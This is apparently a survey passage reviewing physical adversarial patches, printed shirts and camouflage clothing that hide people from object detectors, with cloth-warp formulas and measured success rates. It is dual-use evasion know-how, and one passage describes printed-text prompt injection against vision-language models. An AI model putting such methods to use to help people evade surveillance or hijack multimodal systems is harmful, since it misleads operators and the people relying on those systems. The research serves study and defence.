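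An attacker who doesn't know the target detector won't necessarily do better by computing a patch against several detectors. When Wu and colleagues computed a patch against YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and a Faster R-CNN together, it left YOLOv3 with an average precision (AP) of 29.8, compared with 18.1 for a patch computed against YOLOv2 alone. Retraining the target didn't protect it either, since the YOLOv2 patch lowered the AP of a copy of YOLOv2 trained from scratch to 7.5.

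The patterns also worked on objects other than people. On another set of photographs, a patch designed to hide people cut the AP for televisions from 75.4 to 12.4, while a grey patch cut it only to 61.8. This makes sense for an attack that lowers objectness scores.

### From posters to sweatshirts

Printing made the attacks less reliable. Wu and colleagues printed ten posters and photographed each one held at two heights, from two distances, in 15 locations, for a total of 630 photographs including controls. They present the results as charts, so few exact figures are available.

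The YOLOv2 pattern again lowered AP the most. The same poster worked poorly when held upside down, although it covered the same area in the same colours. This is good evidence that detectors react to the particular pattern, and it suggests that an attacker can't just wear something similar.

No poster had much effect on R50-FPN, even though the digital version of the YOLOv2 pattern had cut that detector's AP to 21.5. The easiest detector to fool was FCOS, a one-stage detector that the team hadn't used in training. Plain posters didn't fool it. Digital tests predicted fairly well which posters would work best, but not how well they would work on a given detector.

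To find out why printed patches were weaker, Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls" by printing 20 photographs of people, laying small paper patches over them, and photographing the result. This avoided the difficulties of testing on a real person in a real place, but the patches worked only slightly better than the posters had. The team concluded that most of the loss comes from the camera, through pixelation, compression and automatic processing. The dolls can't fully separate the camera's effect from the printer's, though the team considered the printouts very accurate.

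They then put the patterns on sweatshirts and photographed a person wearing them at ten locations, from the front and back and from two distances. The patterns designed for YOLOv2 hid the wearer from it in about half of the photographs but did not transfer well to other detectors. Larger patterns worked better than smaller ones, and repeating a patch to cover the whole garment did not make it less effective. FCOS had been easy to fool with posters but resisted the sweatshirts. The team suggest this is because a patterned shirt looks more like the clothing in FCOS's training photographs than a poster does.

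### Size, distance, angle and light

The number of pixels that a patch fills limits how much of the pattern a detector receives. For a patch facing the camera,

width in pixels ≈ f × W / Z

where W is the patch's real width, Z is its distance and f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, tested patterned clothes with a surveillance camera that records images 1,920 pixels wide over an angle of 87.6 degrees, which makes f about 1,000. A 40 cm board would be 80 pixels wide at 5 m and 20 pixels wide at 20 m. Detectors often shrink the image before processing it. At 416 pixels across, the input size that Huang and colleagues used, the board would be 17 pixels wide at 5 m and 4 at 20 m, too few to show any detail.

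In Eykholt and colleagues' work on stop signs, the camera still captured the sign's shape, colour and lettering from far away, in poor light or at a sharp angle, but it lost the details of the adversarial pattern.

A printed patch can work only at short range. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a test in which researchers fixed an A4 print to a pedestrian's chest and filmed it from an approaching car. The small detector YOLOv4-tiny detected the pedestrian with confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but with the patch it missed them continuously from 4 m away until the car arrived. Those last 4 m took more than two seconds, which implies an average speed below 7.2 km/h. At 30 km/h, a car covers 4 m in about half a second, so to stop in time it would need to start braking well before the patch took effect.

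*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports 20 trials at each combination of three distances and three angles. The 24 cm patch was more effective at 1 and 1.5 m than at 0.5 m, and more effective facing the camera directly than at 30 degrees to either side. The paper counts 1.5 m as long range, but ceiling cameras in shops are rarely that close to people.

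In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) varied one condition at a time. They placed a printed patch beside a group of objects, including a cup and a tennis racket, so that it couldn't block the view of them. They measured YOLOv3's mean average precision (mAP), which is AP averaged over object types.

Larger patches suppressed more detections across the tested widths, which ranged from 10% to 30% of the image's width. In digital tests, the patch stopped affecting detection of the racket once the gap between them reached about 400 pixels. The printed patch still worked when tilted or turned by up to about 40 degrees, but it failed when rotated more than 20 degrees about the z-axis, by convention the line from the camera to the scene. Brown and colleagues likewise advise keeping their sticker within 20 degrees of upright. Someone walking normally stays within that limit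 but can easily turn more than 40 degrees away from a camera.

Lighting was harder to simulate than geometry. The printed patch lost its effect when the image became overexposed, while a digital copy worked at every brightness. Schack and colleagues also lit the scene with a coloured lamp and trained a small neural network to reproduce the lamp's effect digitally. The detector's mAP was 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in the simulated one, so the simulation made the attack look much stronger than it was.

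Other patches have lost even more of their effect when printed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), a printed patch lowered average confidence only about a fifth to a quarter as much as a digital one. YOLOv3's average confidence was 0.96 without a patch, 0.55 with a digital patch and 0.88 with a printed one, while Faster R-CNN's was 0.98, 0.77 and 0.93.

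A patch's effect may also depend on the exact object it is stuck on. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes a pilot with four photographs, in which a printed patch made YOLOv5 classify a bottle as a chair from 40 cm away. When the patch was on two other bottles, YOLOv5 still labeled them as bottles but put the bounding box in the wrong place.

### Patches that look natural

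Hu and colleagues' dog pictures hid people less well than unrestricted patterns did. The 2023 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* describes the same trade-off between looking natural and being effective for other patches made with GANs.

Researchers disagree about how much diffusion models improve natural-looking patches. *Diffusion to Confusion* describes its patches' attack performance as "acceptable", while Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024), in *BadPatch*, report matching the best patterns not designed to look natural. Their method lets an attacker start from a chosen picture. The software finds noise from which a diffusion model would reproduce that picture, then adjusts the generated image to hide people from detectors while keeping its subject recognisable.

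Most of these methods need white-box access. Lapid et al. (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, instead search for a natural-looking patch by submitting images to the detector and using its outputs.

Two recent simulations gave opposite results on whether natural-looking patches work better than unnatural ones. Huang and colleagues rendered patches released by earlier teams onto the clothes of simulated pedestrians seen from above. YOLOv2 missed 69.1% of people with Hu and colleagues' natural-looking patch, 52.6% with Thys and colleagues' unnatural one and 13.3% with plain grey. In *MotionPatch*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) placed moving figures in reconstructed driving scenes. Averaged over three detectors and three collections of footage, the natural-looking method succeeded 19.4% of the time and the older, unrestricted one 23.5%. Huang and colleagues' result may reflect the particular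 patches that each team released, so it isn't strong evidence that a patch can look natural without becoming less effective.

A natural-looking picture is also less useful on a board than on a shirt, because anyone holding a 40 cm picture of a dog against their chest will attract attention, however realistic the picture is.

### Newer detectors

The patterns made for YOLOv2 have little effect on recent detectors. Huang et al. also tested the patches released by Thys et al., Xu et al. and Hu et al. on the smallest versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12. These detectors still found 92% to 98% of the simulated people.

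Tests on photographs of real garments also suggest that old adversarial patterns no longer work on newer detectors, but that the method for computing them still does. The *BadPatch* team published over a thousand pictures of people in adversarial T-shirts, which Liang and colleagues included in their tests of newer models. All six detectors found the person in every one of the 41 pictures set aside for testing. Liang and colleagues then pasted new patches onto the pictures, computed separately against YOLO11s and YOLO26s. Each detector missed the person in every picture where it had found them with a grey patch instead.

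*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* also reports strong results for the 2019 method on newer detectors, presumably with a new patch for each. The method reduced YOLOv8's score to 16.2 and YOLOv9's to 15.8, on a scale where each detector scores 100 without a patch. Part of that drop must come from covering the body, but the comparison has no grey patch to measure how much.

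Transformer-based detectors are vulnerable too. In the *MotionPatch* simulations, the 2019 method succeeded against Deformable DETR in 17.6% to 36.4% of cases, depending on the footage. The range was 15.5% to 40.7% for YOLOv5 and 4.4% to 25.7% for Faster R-CNN. Liang and colleagues tried their patches on street photographs from a self-driving car dataset that they hadn't used in training. The success rate was 80.4% against the transformer-based RT-DETRv2, 86.1% against YOLO11s and 38.7% against YOLO26s.

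A pattern may be much less effective against other detectors if it was computed against the wrong kind. Huang and colleagues' clothing patterns had success rates of 74% to 75% when computed against Deformable DETR and tested on YOLO models, but 16% to 62% when computed against YOLO models and tested on Deformable DETR.

### Vision-language models

How well a patch works against a vision-language model depends heavily on how the model formats its answer. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B start with a special marker that opens a bounding box, so a patch that makes this marker unlikely can suppress the whole box. Liang and colleagues' digital patches made these two models fail on 57.7% and 55.2% of photographs, respectively, nearly always by returning no box.

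The three models that write the coordinates as ordinary text, including Qwen3-VL-2B, failed less often, on 9.2% to 20.1% of photographs. They may not be safer, though, because the attack tried to prevent a box from appearing, and an attack designed to move the box might work better against them.

The wording of the request also matters. With the same patch, MiniCPM-V 4.6's failure rate rose from 9.2% to 42.7% when Liang and colleagues rephrased the request to locate the person. InternVL3-2B's fell from 57.7% to 28.0% with a different rewording. An attacker on the street wouldn't normally know what the operator had asked the model. These are digital results, and the losses other teams measured in printing suggest that real success rates could be much lower.

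*PhysPatch* (2025) describes a printable patch for attacking multimodal driving systems, with software that chooses its pattern, shape and position. A simpler approach is to print an instruction in words. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of such text, placed on objects, against ten models. The tests covered question answering, planning and navigation, in simulated and real settings. The attack had success rates of up to 98% and required no access to the models or knowledge of the user's request. The text has to be legible to the camera, so bystanders may be able to read it too.

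## Shirts with a printed panel and the problem of moving cloth

A printed shirt is less awkward than a board, but patterns made for flat board mostly stop working on cloth. Xu and colleagues computed a T-shirt pattern with the method behind Thys and colleagues' cardboard patch, printed it on a white shirt and filmed people walking in it. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in only 18% of frames. In *3D Invisible Cloak*, Xue, He and colleagues (2020) printed the patch that Thys and colleagues had released and got 17% in photographs.

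### What a body does to a flat pattern

A board moves as one piece. If the holder tilts it or steps back, the whole pattern slants or shrinks together and its straight lines stay straight, so EOT can simulate the change with a few random numbers. On a shirt, each part of the pattern moves separately. A fold hides a strip of the print and brings together areas that were several centimetres apart. Cloth also stretches over the chest and hangs loose at the waist, and these distortions change with every step.

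Turning distorts the pattern on a shirt more than the pattern on a flat board because the shirt's print wraps around the body. Suppose the torso is a cylinder with a radius of 15 cm and the print is 30 cm wide. The print then covers an arc of about 115 degrees. When the wearer faces the camera, the print's side edges are angled 57 degrees away from it, and the pattern there appears at 54% of its true width. At the far edge, this falls to 22% after the wearer turns 20 degrees and to 5% after 30 degrees, while a flat board turned 30 degrees still shows 87% of its width. Real chests are flatter than a cylinder, so the true loss is somewhat smaller.

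Arms can also cover part of the print. Xue and colleagues put black stickers of different sizes on a shirt with a 29 by 43 cm print. The shirt still worked with 20% of the print covered and failed at 22%, though they show this with example photographs and don't give success rates. A forearm 8 cm wide across the full width of that print would cover about 19% of it.

### Recording real folds with a checkerboard

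Xu and colleagues wanted to optimise their pattern over the folds that real shirts make, so they measured those folds by printing a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filming people moving around in it, indoors and on the street. They recorded 40 videos of 5 to 10 seconds each, with 2,003 frames in total, and used 30 of the videos for training and 10 for testing.

A checkerboard is useful because camera-calibration software can find the points where its squares meet, which here formed an 8 by 16 grid. The software sometimes missed a few points, so the team couldn't pair them between frames by their order. They marked four corners of the shirt area by hand in each frame and used these to line up the two frames roughly. They then paired each point with its nearest neighbour in the other frame, and dropped it if the neighbour was too far away.

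The matched points show how 128 spots on the shirt moved at most, but the pattern also has to move in between them. To fill the gaps, Xu and colleagues used a thin-plate spline (TPS), a formula named after a thin metal sheet that bends smoothly when someone pushes it at a few points:

Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σᵢ cᵢ U(‖p̂ᵢ − p‖), where U(r) = r² log r

Here p is a pixel at horizontal position φ and vertical position ψ in the first frame, and Δ(p) is how far it moves horizontally or vertically by the second frame. The software fits the formula separately for each direction.

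The term a₀ moves every pixel by the same amount. The terms a₁φ and a₂ψ make the movement grow steadily across the shirt, which stretches, slants or rotates the pattern. For example, if a₀ is 3 and a₁ is 0.1 in the horizontal fit and all other coefficients are zero, a pixel at φ = 0 moves 3 pixels to the right and one at φ = 100 moves 13, so the pattern becomes 10% wider.

The sum at the end describes how the cloth bends. p̂ᵢ is the position of the i-th matched point, ‖p̂ᵢ − p‖ is its distance from the pixel, and cᵢ sets how strongly that point affects the bending around it. To find a and c, the software solves linear equations that make every matched point land at its observed position in the second frame. With all 128 points matched, there are 131 unknowns for each direction. The formula probably works better for ripples than for deep folds, since points hidden by a fold can't be matched.

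Before pasting the pattern over the checkerboard, the software warps it to match how the real shirt warped. The rest of the training follows the usual loop.

### How well the T-shirt worked

In the digital tests, Xu and colleagues pasted the pattern onto the shirts in 10 held-out videos. They counted a frame as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and still found the person in ordinary clothes. The attack success rate (ASR) was 74% against YOLOv2 and 61% against Faster R-CNN. Without the cloth warps, the rates fell to 48% and 34%.

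They then printed the pattern on a white T-shirt and recorded 24 new videos, 928 frames in all, of two or three people walking, one of them in the shirt. Some of these videos used people and places that didn't appear in the training footage. These are the success rates:

| Pattern on the shirt | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors | New places and people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier patch method | YOLOv2 | 19% | 17% | 17% | 18% |
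| New method, no cloth warps | YOLOv2 | 39% | 36% | 34% | 37% |
| New method with cloth warps | YOLOv2 | 64% | 47% | 59% | 57% |
| Earlier patch method | Faster R-CNN | 15% | 16% | 12% | 14% |
| New method, no cloth warps | Faster R-CNN | 27% | 25% | 25% | 26% |
| New method with cloth warps | Faster R-CNN | 50% | 42% | 48% | 47% |

The cloth warps account for 20 points of the 39-point gap between the earlier method and the new one on YOLOv2. The other 19 presumably come from changes such as the colour formula fitted to printed cloth. The result for new places and people is encouraging for an attacker, because it means the pattern didn't depend on the particular shirts and folds in the training videos.

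The confidence threshold was a high 0.7, though, which makes evading detection easier. Both detectors still found over 97% of people in normal clothing at that setting.

Xu and colleagues also filmed five people who hadn't taken part before. With the camera 1 to 2 m away and pointing straight at the wearer, the shirt hid people from YOLOv2 in 63% of frames when they ran on the spot (52% without the warps), 53% when they crouched (27% without) and 32% when they sat (26% without). The warps helped most with crouching, which bunches the cloth up, and least with sitting, which the team attributes to the body covering part of the print.

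Busy surroundings reduced the ASR less, from 73% in an office to 65% in a car park and 54% at a crossroads with traffic and crowds. A shirt computed without the warps did almost as well in the office (69%) and at the crossroads (51%). The shirt worked well up to 4 m from the camera and up to 20 degrees from head-on, but much less well at 30 degrees. Beyond 7 m the camera couldn't see the pattern clearly.

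### One shirt against two detectors

A shirt computed against one detector was nearly useless against the other, with an ASR of 10% to 13% in the digital tests. Xu and colleagues' method of shifting weight towards the harder detector amounts to

minimise over δ, maximise over w: Σ wᵢ Lᵢ(δ) − (γ/2) Σ (wᵢ − 1/N)²

Lᵢ is the loss against detector i, N is the number of detectors, and the weights w can't be negative and must add up to 1. The full version also has a smoothness penalty. A larger γ keeps the weights closer to equal. With γ at 1, as in the paper's experiments, losses of 0.6 and 0.2 would give weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If γ were zero, all the weight would go to the detector that is harder to fool.

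The resulting pattern achieved 53% against YOLOv2 and 47% against Faster R-CNN. These figures are 21 and 14 points below those of the patterns computed for each detector alone, but far above what either of those patterns achieved on the other detector. An attacker who knows that the camera runs one of two detectors could reasonably accept this loss, but the benefit depends on knowing which detectors are the candidates.

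### Still photographs and moving people

Xue and colleagues took a simpler approach to cloth that didn't involve measuring folds. They added four simulated effects to the usual changes in size, rotation, brightness and noise: overlays that imitate wrinkles, overlays that imitate the curve of a body, tilting, and blocked-out areas. They started the optimisation from a picture of an orange teddy bear because this gave the best results against YOLOv2, which tended to label the resulting pattern as a teddy bear.

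In digital tests on 602 people in a public set of photographs, the pattern with all four effects had an ASR of 86.56%. The team then printed it on a shirt and took 100 photographs at each combination of distance and angle. Outdoors, the average ASR was 93% at 2 m, 93% at 3 m and 69% at 4 m. Indoors, it was 83%, 95% and 61% at the same distances. The best combination of distance and angle reached 100%. Shirts printed with the unmodified starting pictures never worked, so a bright picture on the chest doesn't explain the result.

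The 23-point gap between the paper's headline results, 100% in still photographs and 77% in video, doesn't measure the effect of movement alone, because the videos didn't include the shirt with the four effects. They showed one shirt computed with only the usual changes and another designed so that YOLOv2 wouldn't label the pattern as anything. The 100% is also the best result from many conditions, while the 77% is an average over ten clips.

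A fairer comparison uses the plainer shirt for both. These are its success rates in photographs:

| Distance and setting | Facing the camera | 15 degrees | 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m, outdoors | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 3 m, outdoors | 99% | 90% | 98% |
| 4 m, outdoors | 0% | 5% | 74% |
| 2 m, indoors | 99% | 77% | 45% |
| 3 m, indoors | 97% | 84% | 91% |
| 4 m, indoors | 1% | 15% | 51% |

In photographs, the shirt averaged 69% outdoors and 62% indoors over all nine combinations. In video, it achieved 77% outdoors and 76% indoors, so by this measure it worked better on moving people. But at 2 and 3 m alone, the photograph averages are 90.5% outdoors and 82.2% indoors. If the people in the videos stayed that close, movement lowered the result by roughly 6 to 14 percentage points. The paper says only that the distance in the videos varied, so we can't tell which comparison is right.

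Distance mattered far more than movement. When the wearer faced the camera outdoors, the plainer shirt's result fell from 99% to 0% with one extra metre of distance. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the small print and the iPhone 6s's modest camera. They think the results were better at 4 m and 30 degrees because the camera's limited field of view meant the wearer was closer than intended.

Staying hidden is still harder in video than in photographs. Photographs tend to show poses that people can hold, whereas video also includes mid-stride frames in which the torso twists and an arm swings across the print. Even a wearer who is hidden in most frames can be detected often. At an attack success rate (ASR) of 77%, the detector finds the wearer in 69 frames of a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second.

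Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested a patterned shirt, trousers and hat in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*. YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames, but only 39.6% of the clips had no detection at all, and each clip lasted only about three seconds.

### Ink, fabric, fit and washing

Teams have measured some effects of printing on fabric, colour most of all, and ignored others. Xu and colleagues used their formula for colour on printed cloth. Zhou and colleagues limited their patterns to colours the printer could produce, then transferred the dye onto polyester with heat.

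When Xu and colleagues made the pattern sharper by reducing the smoothness penalty, the digital attack success rate against YOLOv2 rose from 74% to 82%, but the printed shirt's rate fell from 57% to 51%. They suspect that the camera couldn't capture the sharper pattern.

The weave is probably too fine to matter much. With the kind of surveillance camera described earlier, which has a focal length of about 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers roughly 3 mm of cloth at 3 m, which is wider than a T-shirt's threads. Folds are centimetres across, so they show up clearly.

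A larger print hides the wearer much more often. Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, printed one pattern at 35 by 25 cm and at 25 by 19 cm, and filmed someone turning slightly from side to side 2 m from the camera. The larger print hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 43% of frames and the smaller one in 22%. The printing company couldn't guarantee the size of the print, so a shirt ordered this way may not match the design.

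The evidence on fabric types comes from simulation. Zhou and colleagues simulated T-shirts in stiff denim, cotton and light chiffon, and the attack success rate stayed between 90% and 92%. They didn't make real garments in all three fabrics, and their simulated wearer was a man of standard size.

Fit is less well studied. Xue and colleagues show photographs of thin, medium and heavy people whom the detector missed, but give no success rates by body shape. The three actors in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) were all between 175 and 178 cm tall. None of these teams tested the same pattern on shirts that were too small or too large, although a tight shirt stretches the print and a loose one folds more.

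None of them washed a shirt and tested it again either. Fading would shift the colours away from those used in the optimisation, and the print may crack on a shirt worn for months. A pattern with a few large shapes might survive this better than one that relies on exact colours, but that is a guess.

### Replication and later cloth models

Niederhut also tried to reproduce Xu and colleagues' result and got an ASR of 0% against YOLOv2. The detector's average confidence was 0.75, only slightly below the 0.83 it gave for a checkerboard shirt. This is limited evidence against the original result, because Niederhut copied the pattern from a screenshot of the published paper, which may have lost detail, and the print looked smaller than the original. The test also used a lower threshold than Xu and colleagues did (0.4 instead of 0.7), which makes hiding harder. Still, the failure suggests that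 copying a published pattern onto a shirt isn't enough to hide the wearer.

Findings about the warps conflict more directly. Wu and colleagues, whose sweatshirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about half of photographs, also tried thin-plate-spline warps and found that they made the attack worse. They think the warps made the pattern harder to optimise, since it did worse in digital tests too. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues used random crumpling, while Xu and colleagues used warps measured from real shirts. Random warps may require the pattern to work in many shapes that cloth on a body never takes. Nobody has compared the two kinds of warp with everything else equal.

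Most later teams have agreed with Xu and colleagues on using thin-plate-spline warps. *DePatch* (2024) and *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* both include these warps in training, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* describes them as the way to simulate deforming fabric.

Drawing creases directly takes less computation. *DAP* (Guesmi, Ding and colleagues, 2023) picks a random point on the pattern and a direction, then pushes the surrounding pixels that way, with a smaller push for pixels further from the crease. It measures an attack's success as 100 minus the detector's average precision. Against the small detector YOLOv3-tiny, simulated creases cut the success of Hu and colleagues' natural-looking patch from 89.98 to 30.8, while the *DAP* patch lost only 8.9 points. The comparison favours the *DAP*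 patch because it was trained on the same kind of crease.

Guesmi and colleagues also printed both patterns on T-shirts and filmed a participant about 3 m away, who moved around and deliberately wrinkled the print. They report an attack success rate of 65% for their pattern in physical tests. Their 92% figure is the share of missed detections that occurred while the patch was visible, not a success rate.

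Zhou and colleagues simulated the cloth itself. Their software moves a virtual person through a walking cycle and calculates how the garments bend, stretch and collide with the body, varying the cloth's stiffness and weight each time. It then optimises the pattern over the whole walk, with the most emphasis on the frames in which the detector is most confident. When they made real garments from a pattern designed without the cloth simulation, the ASR fell from 86.2% to 56.6%, and the share of clips with no detection fell from 39.6% to 2.1%. This is the best evidence that modelling cloth accurately makes the attack more effective, although these garments covered most of the body and a shirt with one panel might not gain as much.

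A better cloth model doesn't help once the panel has turned out of view. According to *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures*, the success of clothes with isolated patches drops "catastrophically" when the viewing angle changes. This has led researchers towards patterns that cover the whole garment.

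## Clothing patterned all over

When the wearer turns, part of a chest panel moves out of the camera's view. Hu, Huang and colleagues call this the segment-missing problem in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022).

Printing copies of the panel all over the garment helps less than one might expect. Suppose each copy is 30 cm wide and the camera sees 30 cm of the torso. When a copy is centred on the chest, the camera sees the whole pattern. If the wearer turns enough to move the print 10 cm sideways, the camera sees two thirds of one copy and a third of the next, an arrangement the optimiser never tested.

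Hu and colleagues (not the team that made the dog pictures) measured this effect digitally. They treated YOLOv2's detections in unaltered photographs as correct, so its average precision (AP) without an attack was 1. Thys and colleagues' patch lowered it to 0.352 when pasted on whole. Pieces cut at random from a sheet of repeated copies of the patch lowered it only to 0.827, while random colours lowered it to 0.963.

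### A texture that works wherever the camera cuts it

Hu and colleagues therefore used two stages to design a texture in which every piece should fool the detector. They first trained a generator that turns a grid of random numbers into a picture. The generator consists entirely of convolutions, which apply the same small filters at every position, so all parts of the picture have the same statistics. A bigger grid gives a bigger picture without further training. During training, the software pasted the generated patches onto people in photographs and adjusted the generator to lower the average confidence of the detector's boxes. Another term in the loss favored different patches for different inputs, which kept the generator from producing the same patch every time.

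In the second stage, they keep the generator fixed and search for the best input. They optimise a block of 4 by 4 cells and repeat it to fill a grid z of any size:

z(i, j) = block(i mod 4, j mod 4)

Here i and j are the row and column, and "mod 4" means the remainder after dividing by 4. The generator needs a grid at least 9 cells wide, so a 9-cell crop that starts at column 2 uses the block's columns 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 and 2. The software starts the crop somewhere new at each step, so the optimiser also tests pieces that cross the joins between copies of the block. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* points out that the method is still based on patches, because the optimiser only ever handles patch-sized crops.

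Random pieces of the finished texture lowered YOLOv2's AP to 0.362, almost as low as Thys and colleagues' whole patch did. Without the second stage, the AP was 0.470. It was 0.664 when the team optimised a repeating picture directly, without a generator.

The team then printed the texture on polyester and had a tailor make T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Two men and a woman turned slowly in a full circle 2 m from a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. The team averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Against YOLOv2, the dress achieved 89.3%, the T-shirt 77.1%, the skirt 28.7% and random colours 9.2%. The T-shirt's 77.1% is the same as its indoor result, and its average over both settings was 74.3%.

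The T-shirt's success rate was close to 100% from the front and back, but lower from the side, where less of the cloth is visible. T-shirts covered in copies of the two earlier patches stayed below 50% at almost every angle. Distance still reduced the new T-shirt's success rate, from 79.1% at 1.6 m to 25.7% at 7 m.

The team got the 70.1% result against YOLOv3 after shrinking the test footage by half, which someone being filmed by a real camera can't do. The people in the original footage were too large for the detector's middle branch, one of three that handle people of different apparent sizes. The pattern was probably best at fooling the middle branch, because that branch produced most of the boxes in the training photographs.

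A shirt designed for Faster R-CNN had a success rate of 61.7% against YOLOv2, but one designed for YOLOv2 had a success rate of 0% against Faster R-CNN. Wu and colleagues' digital patches transferred better in the other direction, so an attacker can't rely on a general rule about which kind of detector to train against.

### Camouflage fitted to a virtual body

A repeating texture can be made without modelling the body, but it looks strange. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023), by much of the same team, instead fits a camouflage pattern called AdvCaT to a virtual person in a T-shirt and trousers. Camouflage is common on ordinary clothes, and it can cover a whole outfit without looking like one repeated picture.

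The pattern consists of patches of a few fixed colours. Each colour i has a set of control points at positions bᵢⱼ, and a pixel at position x tends to take the colour of the points nearest to it:

wᵢ(x) = Σⱼ exp(−‖x − bᵢⱼ‖ / α)

pᵢ(x) = wᵢ(x) / Σₖ wₖ(x)

The first line adds up the influence of colour i's points, and the second turns that sum into a probability. Suppose the only points are a green one 1 cm from a pixel and a brown one 3 cm from it. The pixel has an 88% chance of being green if α is 1 cm and a 98% chance if α is 0.5 cm, so a smaller α gives sharper borders. The optimiser moves the points, which changes the shapes but not the colours.

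A T-shirt is sewn from flat pieces of cloth. If the software simulates distortion by shifting the pattern on these pieces, colours slide over the cut edges and appear in the wrong place, such as orange from the back on the sleeves. The team therefore made a second flat map in which edges that are sewn together touch. The software distorts the pattern on this map and then transfers the result to the real pieces for printing. It also bends the virtual body and clothes in three dimensions, and renders them most often from the angles at which the detector's confidence is still high.

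Three actors wore the printed clothes and turned in a circle 3 m from a camera. The attack success rate (ASR) against Faster R-CNN was 85.94%, with almost no difference between indoors and outdoors. Clothes designed without the simulated distortions achieved only 19.27%, and ordinary random camouflage achieved 0%. The ASR of the optimised clothes stayed above 61.5% at distances under 4 m. These results are strong evidence that the optimised pattern hides people from that detector at close range. Other detectors were often harder to fool. In simulation, the same pattern had an ASR of 92.22% against the closely related Mask R-CNN but 28.21% against YOLOv3.

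The 2023 paper also found that the usual scoring rule had flattered the earlier texture. Researchers generally count a box as a detection only if it overlaps the person enough. They measure this by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the box shares with the person's true box divided by the total area the two cover. If a detector draws a box around just the middle quarter of someone, the IoU is 0.25. With a minimum of 0.5, this counts as a successful attack, even though the software has plainly noticed something. The choice made an enormous difference in simulated tests against Faster R-CNN:

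| Minimum overlap (IoU) | Thys and colleagues' patch, repeated | Repeatable texture (2022) | AdvCaT camouflage (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85.97% | 99.98% | 99.52% |
| 0.3 | 75.80% | 87.05% | 99.40% |
| 0.1 | 72.27% | 21.73% | 99.21% |
| 0.01 | 69.33% | 1.44% | 95.18% |

The repeatable texture from 2022 mostly made the detector draw badly placed boxes, while the AdvCaT camouflage removed the boxes. The physical tests of the 2022 clothes counted a detection only if its box overlapped the person's true box by at least 0.5 (intersection over union). A badly placed box could therefore count as a miss, so these tests probably overstate how well the clothes hide someone. The AdvCaT tests used a minimum overlap of 0.1.

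### Rendering bodies in motion

AdvCaT's virtual person turns and stretches but doesn't walk or raise an arm. In *UV-Attack*, Li, Liang and Xiao (2025) wanted a pattern that would keep working in poses that hadn't been filmed. They use a short video of a person to train a neural radiance field, a network that learns how a subject looks from any direction. Theirs also takes the pose as an input, so it can draw the same person in a new position.

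Such a network normally stores the colours of the clothes in its parameters, so changing a pattern is slow. Li and colleagues use one that first produces a UV map, which records what part of the body each pixel shows and where on that part it lies. The software then looks up each pixel's colour in a separate flat picture of the clothes. Changing the pattern only requires changing that picture, which takes under half a second per image, compared with 15 minutes to 5 hours for the other models they timed.

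The optimisation extends expectation over transformation (EOT) to poses:

minimise over z: E [ confidence of the box on the person ], averaged over pose, camera, light and background

A diffusion model turns the starting noise z into the pattern. In each round, the software draws 100 poses from a statistical model fitted to the wearer's movements and a public collection of human poses.

The poses used in training greatly affected the ASR. In simulated tests with a minimum overlap of 0.1, the ASR was 25.4% for a pattern trained on a fixed pose, 82.5% for one trained on poses from a video and 85.8% for one trained on sampled poses. Most of the gain therefore came from training on a moving body, and sampling new poses added only about three points.

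The paper's headline figure, 92.7%, also comes from digital tests, and it uses the more lenient overlap threshold of 0.5. For the physical tests, Li and colleagues had the pattern made into long-sleeved tops and trousers. One set of videos, each about a minute long, gave success rates of 84% in a hallway, 83% on a lawn and 80% in a library. Another set, filmed at 1 to 5 m, gave 92% to 98% in various rooms and at various times of day. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference or say how many people wore the printed clothes, although they filmed five people to build the body models. The number of wearers matters because a pattern trained on one virtual person did 20% to 35% worse on another, which they attribute to differences in body shape and movement.

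Zhou and colleagues simulated the cloth as well as the body. They filmed their shirt, trousers and hat from 12 directions around the wearer and from 2.5 to 3 m above the ground, which is closer to how surveillance cameras are mounted. The outfit, optimised against YOLOv3, transferred fairly well to other detectors, with success rates of 84.1% against YOLOv8 and 62.8% against Deformable DETR. When the team optimised each frame separately instead of the whole walk, the share of clips with no detection fell from 39.6% to 4.2%.

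### Camouflage built from tiles

*AdvTiles*, by Wang and colleagues, also uses camouflage but gives the optimiser finer control, through 76 small square tiles that it can reshape and arrange. Each tile has a label on each of its four edges, and two tiles fit together if the labels on their touching edges match.

Choosing a tile is all or nothing, so it has no gradient to follow. The software therefore draws the clothes with the highest-scoring tile in each position, but calculates the gradient as though it had blended all the tiles in proportion to their scores. The penalties discourage visible seams, mismatched edges and the use of only a few tiles. The team renders the wearer with Gaussian splatting, which represents a person as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and makes gradients easy to calculate.

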